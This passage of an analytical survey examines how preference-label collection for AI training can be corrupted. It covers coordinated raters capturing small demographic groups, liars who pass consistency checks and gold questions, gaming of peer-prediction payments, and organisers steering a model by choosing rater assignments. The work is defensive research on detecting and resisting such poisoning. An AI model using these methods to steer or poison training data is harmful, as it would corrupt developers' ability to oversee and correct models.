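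Training models on the proportion of raters who chose each label, instead of on the majority label, didn't help. Models trained either way were right on about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. A model with a separate output for each of 106 raters did worse on disputed posts, at 55%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed when the ratings are collected, for instance by asking raters to score harm on a graded scale.

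Forcing a single choice can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. One example is a question about the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Each prompt had three raters. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, and picking one winner would have discarded the others. But raters accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted each one with that probability regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that they do so for cultural reasons. The evidence for cultural reasons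 is in the raters' written explanations, some of which Chua and colleagues found coherent and locally grounded.

Some disagreement arises because raters have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of such pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, a person's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

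Checking raters against their own earlier answers seems fairer to dissenters than checking them against the crowd, but it still changes the outcome. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, which helps explain why 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped in the filtering test mentioned earlier. Part of this gap may arise because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

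A consistency check also passes anyone who lies consistently. And it can't detect when two honest raters understand the question differently, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive.

### Spam filters that remove dissenters

To test whether a filter removes the right people, researchers need a dataset in which many people rated the same items and someone has identified the spammers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that qualified. One is DICES-350, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 items for safety. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 40 of them marked as spammers.

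Fleisig and colleagues tested three filters. The first scores each rater by their average agreement with the other raters. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but counts disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how often a rater gives the true answer and how often they fall back on a habit, such as always clicking "No".

On DICES, MACE and the agreement score were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average label away from the honest raters' average. CrowdTruth was especially likely to remove people who disagreed.

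The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer erratically. Most of the real spammers answered much like honest raters, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who does that can score higher than an honest rater on a test of agreement. Suppose each honest rater has a 60% chance of saying "No" to each item and a 40% chance of saying "Yes", independently each time. Two honest raters then agree 52% of the time, while someone who always says "No" agrees with an honest rater 60% of the time.

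The spammer labels are judgments, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge. The two datasets' creators combined evidence such as attention checks and manual review, and may have misclassified some people. The spammers were also ordinary ones, and someone trying to steer a model has more reason to look like an honest rater.

### What could take the place of location?

A counterpart to location among raters would have to be something a developer knows about them that predicts their honest disagreements and that they can't easily fake.

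Demographics can help predict a rater's honest opinion. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep the privileges of Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% wanted equal treatment, but among Malay respondents, support was 73%. A developer who predicted that every Malay respondent would support the privileges would do much better than chance but would still be wrong about more than a quarter of those respondents.

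How much of the disagreement between raters demographics can explain also varies from task to task. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) review some studies in which demographics explain a lot of it and others in which they explain little. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent people were, so a developer can't use such traits to screen out unreliable raters either.

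Raters' stated values may come closer to the cause of a disagreement. Ivey and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. But raters can misstate their values, and such claims are hard to test. Jack's node couldn't gain from misreporting its reception because reception predicts how often its reports should be right. A rater's false claim to be conservative doesn't provide a comparable prediction, since conservatives also disagree with one another.

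Expertise is the closest match to a node's sensing ability. A developer can verify a medical licence, and a doctor's answers about drug doses should be more accurate than a layperson's. On these questions it is reasonable to leave out other raters' votes without lowering their reputation, as the fusion centre does with Jack. On a question of values, this would exclude people who have as much right to an opinion as anyone else.

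Developers can also infer groups from past labels, which requires no personal data. Zhang and colleagues describe a radio version that sorts nodes into classes by their detection and false-alarm rates, estimating both as it runs. It has trouble with attackers who coordinate, and this problem would be worse with raters. People who lie together agree with one another, so a clustering method may well put them in their own group, and a rule that protects every group's views would then protect theirs.

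### Fusing by group

Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, is the nearest thing to a cell-based rule for raters. It extends MACE by allowing each item to have a different true answer for each group. In its model, raters give their own group's answer when they are paying attention and otherwise fall back on a personal habit. NUTMEG uses the labels and each rater's group membership to estimate each group's answers and how often each rater pays attention.

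Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume a single truth became worse at finding the minority's answers, while NUTMEG found most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of individual raters' competence were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

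In the earlier example, this approach would compare the dissenter with a group that shares their views. The dissenter would then match on 90% of all 100 comparisons, and their credit weight would rise from 0.44 to 1. The liar's weight would stay at 0.91, because five false answers in 100 have about the same effect in any group. An honest person whose views don't fit their assigned group would still lose weight.

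NUTMEG needs many more labels per item when a group is small. In another simulation, it reached 92% accuracy for a group with 30% of the raters when each item had five labels. For a group with 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item. With five labels assigned at random, 59% of items would have no label from the smaller group, and with 15 labels, 21% still would. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of simply collecting more labels.

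On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's answers predicted each demographic group's ratings of politeness better than models trained on pooled or raw labels, but the methods did not differ significantly for offensiveness. The careless raters in the simulations answered at random, so none of these tests covers liars who join a group and work together.

### How few people it takes to capture a group

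Suppose 150 raters belong to five groups of 60, 45, 20, 15 and 10. An attacker needs 76 of them to control a majority vote of all the raters. But if each group votes separately, six raters, or 4% of the total, can decide what the smallest group appears to believe.

The harm this does depends on how the developer uses the groups' answers. If the model adapts to its users, six people could choose the answers it gives to everyone it places in that group. If the developer wants one answer and gives each group one vote, an attacker can win by capturing the three smallest groups. That takes 25 people (11, eight and six), or 17% of all the raters.

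Once the six liars determine the group's answers, the four honest members seem to be the ones who aren't paying attention, and NUTMEG would probably give them low competence scores.

A radio network can often find a captured cell by comparing it with its neighbours, because signal strengths in nearby cells are physically related. The answers of different rater groups don't have to be related in this way. The developer separated the groups because it expected them to disagree, so an unusual answer from one group is weak evidence that it has been captured. Comparing groups on uncontroversial questions wouldn't help much either, since liars can answer those honestly.

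Developers can make capture harder by checking who belongs to each group, but the checks require personal information. Zhang and colleagues list the loss of location privacy as a drawback of the radio methods, and a database of raters' religion, ethnicity or politics would be much more sensitive than location data.

Choosing a group size involves a trade-off similar to that of choosing a cell size. Larger groups are harder to capture, but they contain more disagreement, and someone in the minority within a large group is again in the dissenter's position.

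### One answer, several answers or a vote

Whether a dissenter's labels are errors depends on what the developer thinks a preference label is.

One view is that each question has a true answer, which raters observe with some noise. This suits arithmetic, working code and most drug doses. If this view is correct, giving a careless rater the same influence as a careful one would be wasteful, and trust weights are the natural tool. Defenders can also argue that much apparent disagreement is just noise, which the "Hello" ratings support. The main objection is that the method doesn't show when the assumption is false. Dawid and Skene's method will produce an answer, and an error rate for each rater, even if the question is which poem is nicer.

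Others, including Chua and colleagues, argue that a question can have several valid answers and that developers should keep them apart. NUTMEG puts a version of this into practice. Keeping the answers apart prevents a majority's taste from being recorded as fact, but someone still has to decide which answers are valid. Chua and colleagues say that an unpopular answer isn't always valid, and that counting votes can't show whether it is. A common mistake about a medicine may have as many supporters as an answer that reflects a genuine difference of values. A model also often has to give one reply, even when several answers are valid.

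A third position treats the result as a policy that people choose by a stated voting rule. Chua and colleagues cite 2024 work on social choice, the study of collective decisions, that treats the method of combining preferences as itself a value judgment. On this view, no vote is an error, so there is no reason to reduce a dissenter's weight. The important questions are who may vote and whether anyone has voted twice. A person who sincerely loves a company's products may vote like everyone else, but someone who votes on the company's instructions is a problem even when their votes are popular. But a vote can get facts wrong, and a majority can outvote a minority on questions that affect the minority most.

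Each fusion rule already builds in one of these positions, whether or not the developer has thought about it.

| Rule | What it presupposes | What happens to an honest minority |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or log-odds weights | One true answer, which the group usually finds | Loses influence, even where it agrees with everyone else |
| Dawid-Skene | One true answer, and steady error rates for each rater | Loses influence, or has its labels reversed if most of them differ |
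| Ordinary reward-model training | One score per response, with random variation in choices | Counts in full, but only narrows the gap between scores |
| Majority vote | One true answer, or a policy chosen by majority | Loses the item but keeps its full vote on others |
| Median of scores | One true value, or a policy with equal numbers wanting more and less | Counts in full, but how far it is from the middle makes no difference |
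| Regularised median or Tournesol's quantile | A policy chosen by a stated rule | Has a limited pull per person, which the quantile makes stronger for low scores |
| Radio cells or NUTMEG | One true answer for each place or group | Keeps its own answer if it has a group and enough labels |

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check for missing preferences before choosing any of these rules, because neither a separate group nor a fair vote can recover an opinion the rater never had.

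Many preference datasets mix all these kinds of questions. The same rater may check a calculation, judge a joke and decide whether a reply about religion is offensive, so one rule is unlikely to suit all of their labels.

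## What do known answers, audits, payments and random assignment add?

To judge raters fairly, a developer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the raters. Radio networks get it from a few sensors that the operator guards, and from what happens when they transmit. In preference labelling, gold questions and audits can provide such evidence wherever a question has a right answer, and audits can work even when most raters are dishonest. Payments can make honesty worthwhile, but they can also reward raters for agreeing on something false. None of these checks helps if every rater is honest but someone chooses the raters to get a particular result.

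### Trusted nodes and collisions

*A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes a reputation scheme by Zeng and colleagues that at first counts only the reports of trusted nodes. *Secure robust collaborative spectrum sensing in the presence of smart attackers* also uses trusted nodes, which help the network find attackers without knowing how many there are or how strongly each one distorts its reports.

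Transmitting provides a second check. If the fusion centre wrongly declares a channel free, the nodes transmit and interfere with the licensee, who complains. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) uses this complaint to reduce trust in every node that reported "idle". It also keeps separate trust scores for different kinds of licensee, because a node may sense some of them better than others. But when the fusion centre declares a channel busy, the honest nodes do not transmit and nobody learns whether the decision was right, so this check cannot catch a node that always reports "busy".

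The closest match to a trusted node is an expert who re-labels a sample of comparisons. A collision corresponds to a later outcome, such as code that crashes or a user who complains about a wrong answer. These outcomes are one-sided here too, because users can complain about the responses a model gives but never see the good ones it has learned to avoid.

### Gold questions

Suppose a developer mixes 30 gold questions into each rater's work and requires at least 24 right answers. The chance that a careful rater who gets 95% of such questions right will fail is below one in a thousand, and so is the chance that someone who clicks at random will pass.

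Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions for preference data must have answers that are certain, because a careful rater may pick either side of an evenly split question. The questions must also look like ordinary comparisons, or raters will answer them carefully and rush the rest.

To find gold questions with little effort, the researchers pick the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. An expert can then remove doubtful cases. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time in the 10% of comparisons where it was most confident. This method could pass on the reward model's faults, though. If false labels had already taught the model to favour a company, honest raters would fail gold questions about that company.

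An experiment with 90 paid raters compared disguised gold questions with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got all their gold questions right were more accurate on the other comparisons than raters who missed at least one, and this gap was larger with the disguised questions. The experiment tested how well the questions identify careless raters, not raters who want to steer a model. Someone who lies only about one company can answer all 30 gold questions honestly, unless some of them concern that company.

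Lazy raters can adapt as well. In the example, someone who clicks at random on one comparison in five would still pass 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that such adaptation limits the value of adding more gold questions. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty over who gets a bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But raters who know the pass mark will reduce their effort until they just clear it, and the uncertainty then shrinks only like 1/√(n log n).

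Paying in proportion to the score works better than a pass-or-fail bonus, according to *How Humans Help LLMs*, which shares several authors with that paper. Under proportional pay, the developer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of checks. If these rates hold for small numbers, going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about 42% under a bonus.

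### Questions without a right answer

No gold question can settle which of two poems is nicer, and an expert's second opinion helps very little. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each comparison, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to side with the majority. A careful rater will agree with the expert 58% of the time and a random clicker 50% of the time. The developer would need about 420 checks to tell them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

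*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking raters against their own earlier answers instead. If a careful rater repeats the same choice 85% of the time (an invented figure), about 16 repeated comparisons are enough to distinguish that rater from one who clicks at random. The developer can also test whether raters have read both responses or can apply a written rule. These checks measure only care, so a rater who lies consistently will pass them all.

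### Learning whom to trust, and on what

An advantage of audits over gold questions is that the developer chooses what to check after the rater has finished, so the rater can't be careful only on the checked items. Audits can also get around the two-world argument by showing the developer which world they are in.

Ghasemi and Crowley build a learning method on this idea. Before choosing each action for the evaluators to score, their learner sees a context x, which is a list of numbers describing the situation. The method works as follows:

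1. For each evaluator m, it predicts a trust weight between 0 and 1, w = 1/(1 + exp(−θₘ · x)). The coefficients θₘ belong to that evaluator alone, so the same person can have a high weight in one context and a low one in another.
2. It estimates the value of each action in this context, adds a margin for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total.
3. In a small random share of rounds, an audit reveals whether the action was good. The method compares each evaluator's score with the result and adjusts θₘ to raise or lower trust in similar contexts. Without an audit, θₘ stays the same.
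4. It updates its estimate for the chosen action by weighted regression. It looks for coefficients b that minimise Σ w(y − b · x)² + λ|b|², where the sum covers every score y that the action has received. The λ term keeps the coefficients small while data is scarce.

The learner therefore uses the unaudited scores to learn about actions but never to judge evaluators, so a false majority can't make itself look reliable. Trusting a liar biases the estimates in a way that more data doesn't fix, whereas ignoring an honest evaluator only wastes data. If the learner throws away three-quarters of the honest scores, the part of its guaranteed maximum loss that depends on those scores doubles.

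Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in a simulation with ten evaluators, five actions and contexts each described by 20 numbers. Two evaluators gave honest scores with random noise added. Three told the truth in half of the contexts and reversed their scores in the other half. The remaining five gave nearly full marks to everything.

Learners that combined the scores by mean or median lost reward at a steady rate, and the median did worse than the mean. The new method's total loss levelled off near 100. It soon gave most of the weight to the two honest raters, and the weight it gave the three who lied part of the time varied with the context.

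A simplified calculation without noise shows how the mean and the median can fail. Suppose a good action is worth 0.8 and a bad one 0.1, in a context where the three liars reverse their scores. The good action gets two scores of 0.8, three of 0.2 and five of 1, so its mean is 0.72 and its median is 0.90. The bad action gets two scores of 0.1, three of 0.9 and five of 1, so its mean is 0.79 and its median is 0.95. Both rules therefore rank the bad action higher.

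This setting is easier than Ghasemi and Crowley's description of it as 80% adversarial suggests. The five evaluators who approve of everything add the same amount to every action's mean, so they can't change how the actions rank. The mean fails only where the three liars outnumber the two honest evaluators.

The learner needed few audits. When fewer than about 1% of rounds were audited, it failed to learn whom to trust. Its results improved steeply as that share rose to about 5%, and hardly at all after that. The paper also lists a learner that uses only the audits. Comparing the two would show how much the untrusted scores add, but the paper doesn't discuss how the audit-only learner performed.

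Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge several limits. The data is synthetic and the mix of evaluators never changes. The guarantee requires a fairly simple, fixed boundary between the contexts where an evaluator is truthful and those where they aren't. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the audits. Small biases in trusted evaluators reduce the reward in every round.

Audits may also miss an evaluator who approves of everything. They cover only the actions that the learner chooses, and a good learner mostly chooses good ones, so this evaluator would match most of the audits. With preference labels, a developer can avoid this by shuffling the two responses, so that someone who always picks the first matches only half the audits.

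The 5% audit rate is unlikely to carry over directly. Over 5,000 simulated rounds, it produces about 250 audits, each covering all ten evaluators. A MultiPref rater with 184 labels would get about nine audits, far too few to learn a separate level of trust for each of many subjects. If that rater lied on ten labels, a 5% audit would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The developer would need to audit 26% of the labels to have a 95% chance of checking at least one false label.

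Audits need fewer checks when they target subjects where someone would profit from lying. If a product appears in 200 comparisons and two-thirds of the labels are false, checking 50 of them would make the problem obvious, but the developer has to think of checking that product first.

### Scoring a report against someone else's

Audits catch false reports afterwards, whereas payments are meant to remove the reason for making them. Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

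*Incentive Attack Prevention for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* (Gan, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to radio. Each node states the probability that another randomly chosen node will report "busy", once before sensing and once after. If the second probability is higher, the fusion centre infers that the node sensed a transmission. A node that predicts x earns 2x − x² if the other node reports "busy" and 1 − x² if it reports "idle". On average, a node earns most by stating the probability it believes.

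Suppose the channel is busy half the time and both nodes are honest, with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1. Before sensing, each node should predict a 45% chance that the other will report the channel busy.

| What the node senses | Right prediction of "busy" | Average score if honest | Average score if it pretends to have sensed the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 72% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Idle | 23% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

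A node that lies loses about 0.25 points. But a node that has sensed a transmission could report 44.9%, just below its first figure, and still register as "idle" while losing only 0.07 points. Gan and colleagues therefore ignore nodes whose two predictions are too close together, which forces liars to make claims that lose them more points.

The fusion centre also excludes the nodes with the lowest total scores. In simulations with 200 nodes, of which 43% to 50% attacked together, the error rate was generally about a fifth of that under a majority vote. No loss would deter these attackers, so the improvement came from identifying them. The scores don't depend on the network's combined decision, so they avoid the circularity of most trust weights, but they still work only if most of the other nodes are honest.

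The scheme would record the wrong vote for a rater who knows they are in a minority. Before reading two shuffled responses, a rater can only give another rater a 50% chance of choosing A. Suppose that after reading them the rater prefers A but knows that 80% of people will prefer B. Their honest prediction for A falls to 20%, so the aggregator records a vote for B.

### Fines for attackers who calculate

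A payment or fine deters a rational attacker only if it exceeds the attacker's gain. *Attack Prevention for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Duan, Min and colleagues, 2011) studies attackers who want an idle channel to themselves. In the network it describes, one "busy" report keeps the honest nodes silent. The attackers overhear everyone else's reports, send a false "busy" and then transmit alone.

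In the defence, the fusion centre fines every node if someone collides with the licensee after a "busy" announcement. Such a collision means that at least one node has broken the rules, and because every node is fined, the fusion centre doesn't have to identify the attacker. Duan and colleagues prove that a large enough fine prevents every attack, so nobody has to pay it.

The size of that fine is a serious problem. With 11 nodes that each err 8% of the time and a channel that is idle 60% of the time, their formula requires a fine of more than 600 billion times the value of using the channel for one slot. When all 11 nodes sense an idle channel, it almost certainly is idle, so a cheat would almost never cause a collision. (The formula assumes that nodes make mistakes independently. If they often missed the same signal, collisions would be more common and a smaller fine would do.)

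Duan and colleagues also consider ending the cooperation for good after such a collision. This deters only attackers who value future access enough. A developer can similarly withhold a rater's pay or dismiss them, but neither will deter a rater whom a company pays more to report falsely than the job is worth. Fining every rater for a bad outcome would mostly punish honest people.

### Paying preference raters for agreement

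The simplest payment gives a rater one point for agreeing with another rater and deducts one for disagreeing. If honest raters are right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of comparisons and earn an average of 0.25 points per comparison. A rater who reverses every judgment while the others stay honest loses an average of 0.25, and one who clicks at random averages zero.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extend this payment to rankings by scoring each pair of items by whether two people's rankings agree on it, and name RLHF as one use. Their main condition is that a person's honest comparison must be more likely to match someone else's than to contradict it, whatever else the person knows. Then, if everyone else is honest, being honest gives a person the best chance of reaching any given level of pay. This matters to raters who need a minimum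 score to keep their jobs, because they care about more than their average score.

The researchers also tested the payment on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where people's tastes differ and the condition may not hold. People's actual rankings tended to earn more than random ones, though not at every level of pay. The more the researchers scrambled a ranking, the less it earned on average.

The condition fails for a known minority. If 70% of people prefer A and everyone knows it, someone who prefers B loses an average of 0.4 points per comparison by saying so and would gain 0.4 by claiming to prefer A. The payment would give this person a reason to hide a disagreement that a developer may want to record.

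It also fails when raters coordinate. If everyone always picks the first response, each rater earns a full point, four times what they would earn by answering honestly. Chen and colleagues recommend shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater, so that the first response is not the same for everyone. But raters can still coordinate on any feature they all recognise, such as length. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions.

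Company loyalists could coordinate in this way without discussion. Suppose the company's response is better half the time. A loyalist always agrees with other loyalists and agrees with honest raters half the time, so a loyalist's average pay equals the loyalists' share of the raters. Honest raters earn an average of 0.25 times their own share of the raters. Loyalists therefore earn more than honest raters once they make up more than 20% of the raters.

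*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game. The workers quickly settled on untruthful reports that paid more, and people with no incentive to be truthful were more honest than they were. The game displayed the possible earnings, which made coordination easy, and telling the truth took no effort. Payments may be more useful in real labelling, where honest work is tiring.

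All of these payment schemes need raters' work to overlap, because agreement can't be measured on a comparison that only one person has judged. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), by three of the same researchers, reduces this problem by scoring a rater's choice against two other people's choices on related pairs. If you put A above B, your score rises if one of them puts A above C and falls if the other puts B above C. This still requires a third response to the same prompt, and many preference datasets have only two.

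### Who decides which rater sees which question?

The methods described so far are meant to find faults in labels or raters. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that an organiser can steer a model by choosing who judges what, even when every label is honest.

Their theory includes a case with 27 people and three options. On each of the three pairs, 15 people prefer one option and 12 prefer the other. Each person judges only two of the pairs, so each pair gets 18 votes. An organiser who knows everyone's ranking can assign the pairs so that the less popular option wins each one 10 to 8, even though nobody lies. This is possible only when opinion is closely divided, since a lead of more than nine votes among the 27 would survive any such assignment.

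A real organiser would have to guess people's answers from their past judgments. The researchers tested this with the DICES safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In the smaller designs, 104 people each judged three training items, and each item had three judges. Using each person's judgments of 100 earlier items, a program assigned people to produce as many "unsafe" judgments as it could. It had to keep everyone's workload, the number of judges per item and the gender balance of each panel the same.

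The researchers then looked up the real judgments for those assignments, trained a language model on them and counted how many new items it flagged as unsafe. They compared this count with the average for six sets of assignments made without using people's judgments.

| Design | Judgments used in training | Change in items flagged, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
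| Second split | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger collection, fewer items | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger collection, more items | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point change is not typical. The first two rows come from the same people doing the same amount of work, with the items split differently. In a related test, steering changed more training judgments in the second split than in the first, so the size of the effect must depend on more than how many judgments the organiser can influence. One likely reason is that a model flags an item only when its score crosses a threshold, so a small change in scores matters more when many are already close to that threshold. For the last row, an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments found a change in the opposite direction, of −5.5 points.

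A second dataset, containing 48 people's ratings of how hazardous short road videos looked, gives steadier evidence. Steering moved one model's ratings up by 3.6 points or down by 3.5 on a 100-point scale, and both intervals exclude zero. When the program kept each person's history but shuffled which videos their past ratings belonged to, the gap between upward and downward steering disappeared. So the organiser's ability to steer the ratings came from knowing which videos each person reacts strongly to, not just who gives high ratings.

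Robust fusion offers no protection here. Trust weights and outlier tests have no false reports to detect, and a median of honest labels still reflects how the panel was hand-picked. Audits of individual labels would reveal nothing wrong either. The program would also pass a check that each person did equal work and each panel had the right demographic mix, because it preserved both.

The remedy is to take some of the choice away from the organiser. The researchers fixed half of the road-video assignments by a public rule that did not depend on people's judgments, and the organiser chose the rest. This cut the gap between upward and downward steering from 7.0 points to 2.8 in one model and from 9.0 to 3.5 in another, without losing any labels. A different rule, which fixed how many items of each kind a person judged, reduced the gap on the videos but showed no clear benefit on the chatbot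 conversations.

Assigning all the work at random would stop the organiser from steering individual assignments, though chance would still affect the result. In the largest chatbot design, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on about 13% of decisions. An organiser could still have some influence by making many random draws and keeping a favourite, so someone else should make the draw, or the organiser should have to commit to it in advance.
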